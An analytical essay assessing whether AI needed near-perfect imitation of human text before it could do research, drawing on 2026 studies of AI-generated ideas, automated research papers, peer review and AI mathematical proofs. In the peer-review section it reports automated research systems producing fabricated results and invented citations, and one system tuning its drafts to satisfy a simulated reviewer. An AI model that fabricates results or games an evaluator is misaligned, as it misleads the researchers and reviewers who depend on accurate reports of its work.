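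Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the kinds of ideas that people and models produce. They collected 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works behind each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, which was also one of the nine, then sorted the ideas by motivation and method:

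| | Human papers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Main method combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Using only the category of an idea's motivation, someone who knew these patterns could tell a model's idea from a human one 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which asked the models to find gaps across the papers they had just read. The models had also been post-trained, so the result doesn't show what ideas a pure text predictor would suggest.

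A different mix of ideas isn't necessarily worse, either. As with Go, a model can be easy to recognise and still be good at the task. The automatic ratings put ideas from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly ahead of the human ones for identifying a specific problem and avoiding boilerplate.

### A crank's proof

A text predictor also imitates people who are wrong. If someone asks it to prove a famous open conjecture, it may write the kind of proof that a crank would post online. Suppose cranks wrote 999 of every 1,000 web pages that claim such a proof. Given only the claim, a perfect predictor would continue as a crank would 99.9% of the time, so lowering an imperfect model's loss would make it better at imitating cranks.

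The user can add context to the prompt, such as the name of a respected journal. If the odds that a serious mathematician wrote the page start at about 1 to 1,000, and the journal's name is 1,000 times as common on serious mathematicians' pages as on others, adding it makes the odds about even. But if nobody has solved the problem, the page might also be a hoax or fiction, and a good predictor would account for that.

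Developers can also reduce the human errors a model copies by having it choose the most probable continuation instead of sampling. Suppose 60% of authors get each step of a ten-step calculation right, and the rest make various different mistakes. A model that samples each step in proportion to these frequencies gets all ten right only 0.6% of the time, while a model that always chooses the most common step gets the whole calculation right. But choosing the most common step makes errors more likely if most authors make the same mistake, as they might in the proof of an open problem.

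The strongest reply is that a good predictor has to tell cranks from mathematicians, because they write different things. Post-training can then reward the model for writing like the mathematicians, or for producing proofs that pass a checker. This answers the objection if the model has learned enough mathematics to write correct proofs, but if it has learned only to recognise the two styles, post-training may just make its wrong proofs read more like a mathematician's.

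### Does understanding matter?

Some philosophers and linguists argue that no amount of convincing text shows understanding. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and answers by looking up the next line. It would pass a Turing test of that length, but Block argued that it would be no more intelligent than a toaster.

A machine doesn't have to understand a result for the result to be useful to someone. A table of correct proofs of open problems would be very useful, for example. But somebody would have had to do the research to fill it in, so the example shows only that output can be separated from the work that produced it.

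No real model could work this way. If the entropy of text is 1.69 nats per token, there are about 10^7,340 typical texts of 10,000 tokens. The model in the earlier forecast had 500 trillion parameters, far too few to store them all, so it would need procedures that work for texts it had never seen.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a different thought experiment in 2020. Two people on separate islands send messages through an underwater cable, and an octopus listens in. It learns the patterns so well that it can cut the cable and reply in place of one person. Then the other person asks how to fight off an angry bear with sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give a useful answer.

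Harnad called the underlying difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Computers manipulate symbols that mean something to the people who read them but not to the computer. He suggested grounding the symbols in an ability to recognise and handle the things they refer to.

The question about the bear reveals that the octopus isn't a person, so the octopus isn't a counterexample to the argument that indistinguishability implies competence. It does show that a model can pass for a person in familiar conversations and fail in a new situation. Research requires handling new situations, so this kind of failure matters in practice, whichever account of meaning is right. If a model has no grounding but never fails observably, the lack of grounding doesn't affect a forecast of what it can do.

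### Good ideas on paper

An experiment with research ideas shows that judgments based on text can be unreliable. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started with ideas about language models, some from human experts and some from a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers had already rated the written ideas. Si and colleagues randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and writing a short paper. Another group of reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

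| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | AI ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher before the work, and their scores fell significantly more afterwards. Their lower final scores could be due to chance, because the difference isn't significant when each idea counts once. So the experiment shows that experts who read the proposals overrated the AI's ideas, but not that those ideas were worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also old by now, and newer models may propose ideas that work better in practice.

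### AI-written papers in peer review

Peer review is the closest real equivalent of the forecasters' test, and an automated research system called the AI Scientist has passed a modest version of it. One of its manuscripts got through the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026).

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a whole body of work instead of a selected paper. Its system ran for 417 hours and wrote 166 papers on AI, at about $1,120 each. Volunteer experts with access to the code, logs and data wrote 282 reviews, covering 140 of the papers. The average rating was 3.17 out of 10, and the threshold for acceptance was 6. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only 2 averaged 6.

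Reviewers gave higher marks for presentation (2.46 out of 4) than for soundness (2.15) or contribution (2.00). They also flagged research integrity problems in 27.9% of the papers, in an audit that covered fabricated results and invented citations. *ScientistOne* (2026) found a wider gap between clarity and soundness when an AI reviewer scored papers from several automated systems. The systems' average marks ranged from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 4 for clarity and from 1.1 to 2.3 for soundness.

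AI reviewers are unreliable judges. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), one recommended accepting 76% of sampled papers that a leading conference had accepted, but also 52% of those it had rejected. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers. Yet King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than well-paid experts' reviews on every measure they could construct. These results are compatible because a reviewer can give excellent comments on honest papers and still miss a fabricated one.

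An editor can also question the author. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how people who submitted suspected AI-written papers to a machine learning journal couldn't answer basic questions about them. The judge in the Direct Approach only reads and can't ask such questions, as Turing's interrogator could. A model might have answered better than these human authors did.

The strongest recent results come from Google. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave an automated system 107 research problems from recent conference papers, and it beat the published method on 86 of them, by an average of 25.2%. Two AI reviewers rated its papers above the average for accepted papers at leading conferences. Those ratings are weak evidence because the system revises its drafts to satisfy a simulated reviewer.

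The experiments are much better evidence. In an audit, the ScientistTwo team reran the code, reproduced the reported scores, and found that all 1,814 references existed. The improvements on those 86 problems are real regardless of how the papers read. The system achieved them by proposing methods, testing them, and discarding the ones that failed, which a text predictor can't do by writing alone.

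### The version that survives

The argument holds if the judge can see as much of the work as necessary, check it against the world, and compare it with the work of good researchers. A model that passes that test can do the research, whether or not it understands anything. The judge can check mathematics and much of programming with only the text and a computer, but experimental science also requires the data and sometimes a laboratory.

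A perfect predictor of human text could reason at least as well as the authors it imitates, if the prompt or its post-training led it to imitate good ones. It would still need to run experiments to learn anything that existing text doesn't imply. The forecasters' target of 88 nats per paper guarantees much less, because a model could meet it and still write failed proofs, invent data and almost never make a breakthrough.

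## Did AI need near-perfect imitation of human text before it could do research?

AI did not need near-perfect imitation of human text before it could do research in mathematics. By late 2026 it had proved several of the field's most famous conjectures, though its papers read nothing like a mathematician's.

These results show how loose the Direct Approach's upper bound can be as a guide to dates. They don't refute the approach, because only a model that met the target loss and still couldn't do research would prove it wrong.

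### The results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that by OpenAI's count the papers solve 63% of the problems completely and special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the problems, the release includes a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. More results followed from both OpenAI and Anthropic:

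| Date (2026) | Result | What it means | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | For many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard method of approximation is NP-hard, so probably impractical | OpenAI |
| October | Proof that L = BPL | Random choices give no extra power to a computer with very little memory | OpenAI |
| November | Proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis | The number of primes up to any point stays very close to its predicted value | Anthropic |
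| November | Proof that VP ≠ VNP | No short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a close relative of the determinant | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| December | Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | A space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure | OpenAI |

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described most of these on his blog as they came out. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called the October release one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic's proof gives a slightly stronger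 lower bound on the length of the computation, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The Poincaré result came in six papers dated 4 December, and Lean accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

### How the models worked

The October results came from an internal frontier model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech and colleagues convert that, very roughly, into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. At least one of the biggest results didn't come from this standard procedure and probably took much more compute.

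The model made progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. That is an extraordinary record when each failure used a few hours of computing, though it would be a poor one if the system had to be right every time. Only the best few hundred attempts mattered here. The Direct Approach doesn't account for this kind of selection, because its test is whether a typical sample of the model's writing passes for human.

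*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents base-model losses on OpenAI's own code, which also give some idea of how far the model was from perfect prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

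A model's reducible loss must be at least the difference between its loss and any lower loss another model reaches on the same text, so we can find a lower bound without knowing the entropy. If OpenAI gets to 0.70, the model at 0.76 had a reducible loss of at least 0.06 nats per token, about seven times the forecasters' target of 0.0088. With a slowdown factor of 50, a judge would recognise that base model's code within about 1,500 tokens. This relies on OpenAI's expectation being right, and the gap on mathematics papers could be larger or smaller than the gap on code.

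Better prediction may still have helped a great deal. Pachocki argues that most methods in modern AI use the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and the mathematical breakthroughs did come after the steep fall in OpenAI's loss. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

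### Proofs that don't read like a person's

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture. In messages that Aaronson published, she said the model's paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it used earlier work without explaining how it avoided known impossibility results. The proof depends on a new error-correcting code, which Moshkovitz called "some alien craziness". She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

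A judge who knew the field would need to read very little of this text to conclude that no mathematician wrote it. Some of the clues are faults of presentation, but another is the choice of method, which isn't a fault.

The poor writing does matter, because mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and Aaronson expects them to take years to work out the ideas behind the Riemann proof. A model that met the forecasters' target would presumably write papers that people could follow. But exposition can be done separately from discovery, and is perhaps easier. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, agrees that most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts, and reports that his fellow blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

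### Can people still recognise AI text?

How well readers can tell AI prose from human prose depends on their experience with language models. In 2025 Jenna Russell and colleagues asked people to sort 300 non-fiction articles into human and AI writing. People who rarely used language models did little better than guessing, but the majority vote of five people who often used them for writing was wrong on only one article. These five had learned to notice words and formulaic structures that models often use, and they still did well when the researchers had told the model to disguise its style.

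The slowdown factor therefore varies between human judges. An article that fools one reader can be easy to recognize as AI-written for another who has spent a year using chatbots, so a threshold based on the first reader would let a much worse model pass.

A test of conversation in the same year gave a different result. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play a particular kind of human character, and 36% of the time when they didn't.

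GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both conditions, so the instructions alone took it from easily recognised to more convincing than the real people. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. Judges picked it as the human 23% of the time, slightly more often than they picked GPT-4o (21%), a far more capable system.

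The 2026 comparison of long stories discussed earlier also found no steady movement towards human writing. Post-training probably explains much of this. A base model spreads its probability over the many ways people write, from legal contracts to angry forum posts. Post-training teaches it to answer in one helpful, orderly style. Suppose 1% of human authors write in that style and the model always does. A judge who starts from even odds and sees a passage in that style should favour the model by 100 to 1, well past 90% confidence, even though the style doesn't show whether the passage is correct.

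Post-training can therefore make a model both more capable and easier to recognise as an AI, so a forecaster can't conclude that a model is incompetent just because it fails to pass for human.

### How much compute did it take?

Barnett's central estimate for transformative AI was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, with less than 10^26 FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that some had used considerably less and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

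The gap looks like four to nine orders of magnitude, but several corrections are needed before the numbers can be compared.

"Most" models may not include the strongest ones. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guessed 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0. The disclosure also doesn't identify the models used for the Riemann proof. It seems safer to consider 10^27 FLOP as well.

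Algorithms have also improved since 2022, so each operation now achieves more. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition had halved about every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold gain each year. Progress in language models may have been faster. Over four years, the gains would add up as follows:

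| Yearly gain from algorithms | 10^26 FLOP, in 2022 terms | 10^27 FLOP, in 2022 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^28 |
| 5-fold | 6 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^29 |
| 10-fold | 10^30 | 10^31 |

Barnett's range also depends on the original Chinchilla fit. Under the same assumptions about paper length and slowdown, the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives roughly 4 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^32 FLOP, which removes much of the apparent gap. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP, adjusted for four years of fivefold annual gains, falls inside the corrected range but below its middle.

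Post-training shifts the comparison in the opposite direction. The Direct Approach counts only pretraining, but according to backslashN, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, which can raise ability without changing the loss. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan said Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. If part of the yearly gain in the table comes from this kind of training, that part brought models closer to doing research without lowering their loss toward the target.

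So we can't tell from the compute figures alone how loose the bound is. It could be loose by a factor of ten or many thousands, depending on numbers that the companies keep secret.

The evidence is clearer for long mathematical work, where the Direct Approach's bound was far too high. One of OpenAI's October papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in 199 pages, or about 100,000 tokens at 500 tokens a page. Under the Direct Approach, with a slowdown factor of 50, a model would need a reducible loss of 0.00088 nats per token to write a paper of that length that passed for human. Reaching that loss would take about 3 × 10^39 FLOP under the original fit and 2 × 10^36 under the refit. Even the second figure is more than ten billion times 10^26. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its model's training compute, but nobody could have performed a computation of that size.

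### Is mathematics a special case?

A defender of the Direct Approach can reply that mathematics is unusually easy to check, so it suits reinforcement learning and a low success rate is tolerable. Aaronson noted in November that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed to be retracted, while several without them had.

Most scientists have no such checker. If each of OpenAI's 4,000 attempts cost $1,000 in computing, the 372 successes cost about $11,000 each. If a laboratory had to test 4,000 ideas at $1 million each and the same share succeeded, each success would cost about $11 million. A model that would transform a field with a checker would therefore waste most of the laboratory's money on failed ideas, unless it became much better at judging in advance which ones would work.

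This explains much of the evidence from late 2026. ScientistTwo's successes were in machine learning, where experiments are computer programs, and in METR's and Epoch AI's tests, models did worse on work that was harder to check.

AI has shown some signs of ability beyond pure mathematics. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to compute a nine-loop amplitude in a simplified theory from his former field, and Claude did it within about a month. Such an amplitude is a very precise version of the quantities that describe how particles scatter. Von Hippel deliberately chose a problem that physicists knew how to solve in principle but that seemed out of reach in practice (*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, 2026). The result supports the idea that models can sustain very long calculations, but it required no laboratory work or new theory.

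The 2026 results also don't amount to transformative AI. Epoch AI argues that transformative AI would come from automating a wide range of labour, and gives a 47% chance that this happens before 2043. It thinks a shortage of data on a few essential tasks is more likely to be an obstacle than a shortage of internet text. If so, AI could be superhuman at proofs for years while people are still needed to run clinical trials.

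This defence limits what the mathematical results prove, but it doesn't justify using the target loss to predict when AI will do experimental science or perform whole occupations. If those do take longer, the delay could come from the five years that a trial takes, which would be the same whether the reducible loss was 0.06 or 0.009 nats.
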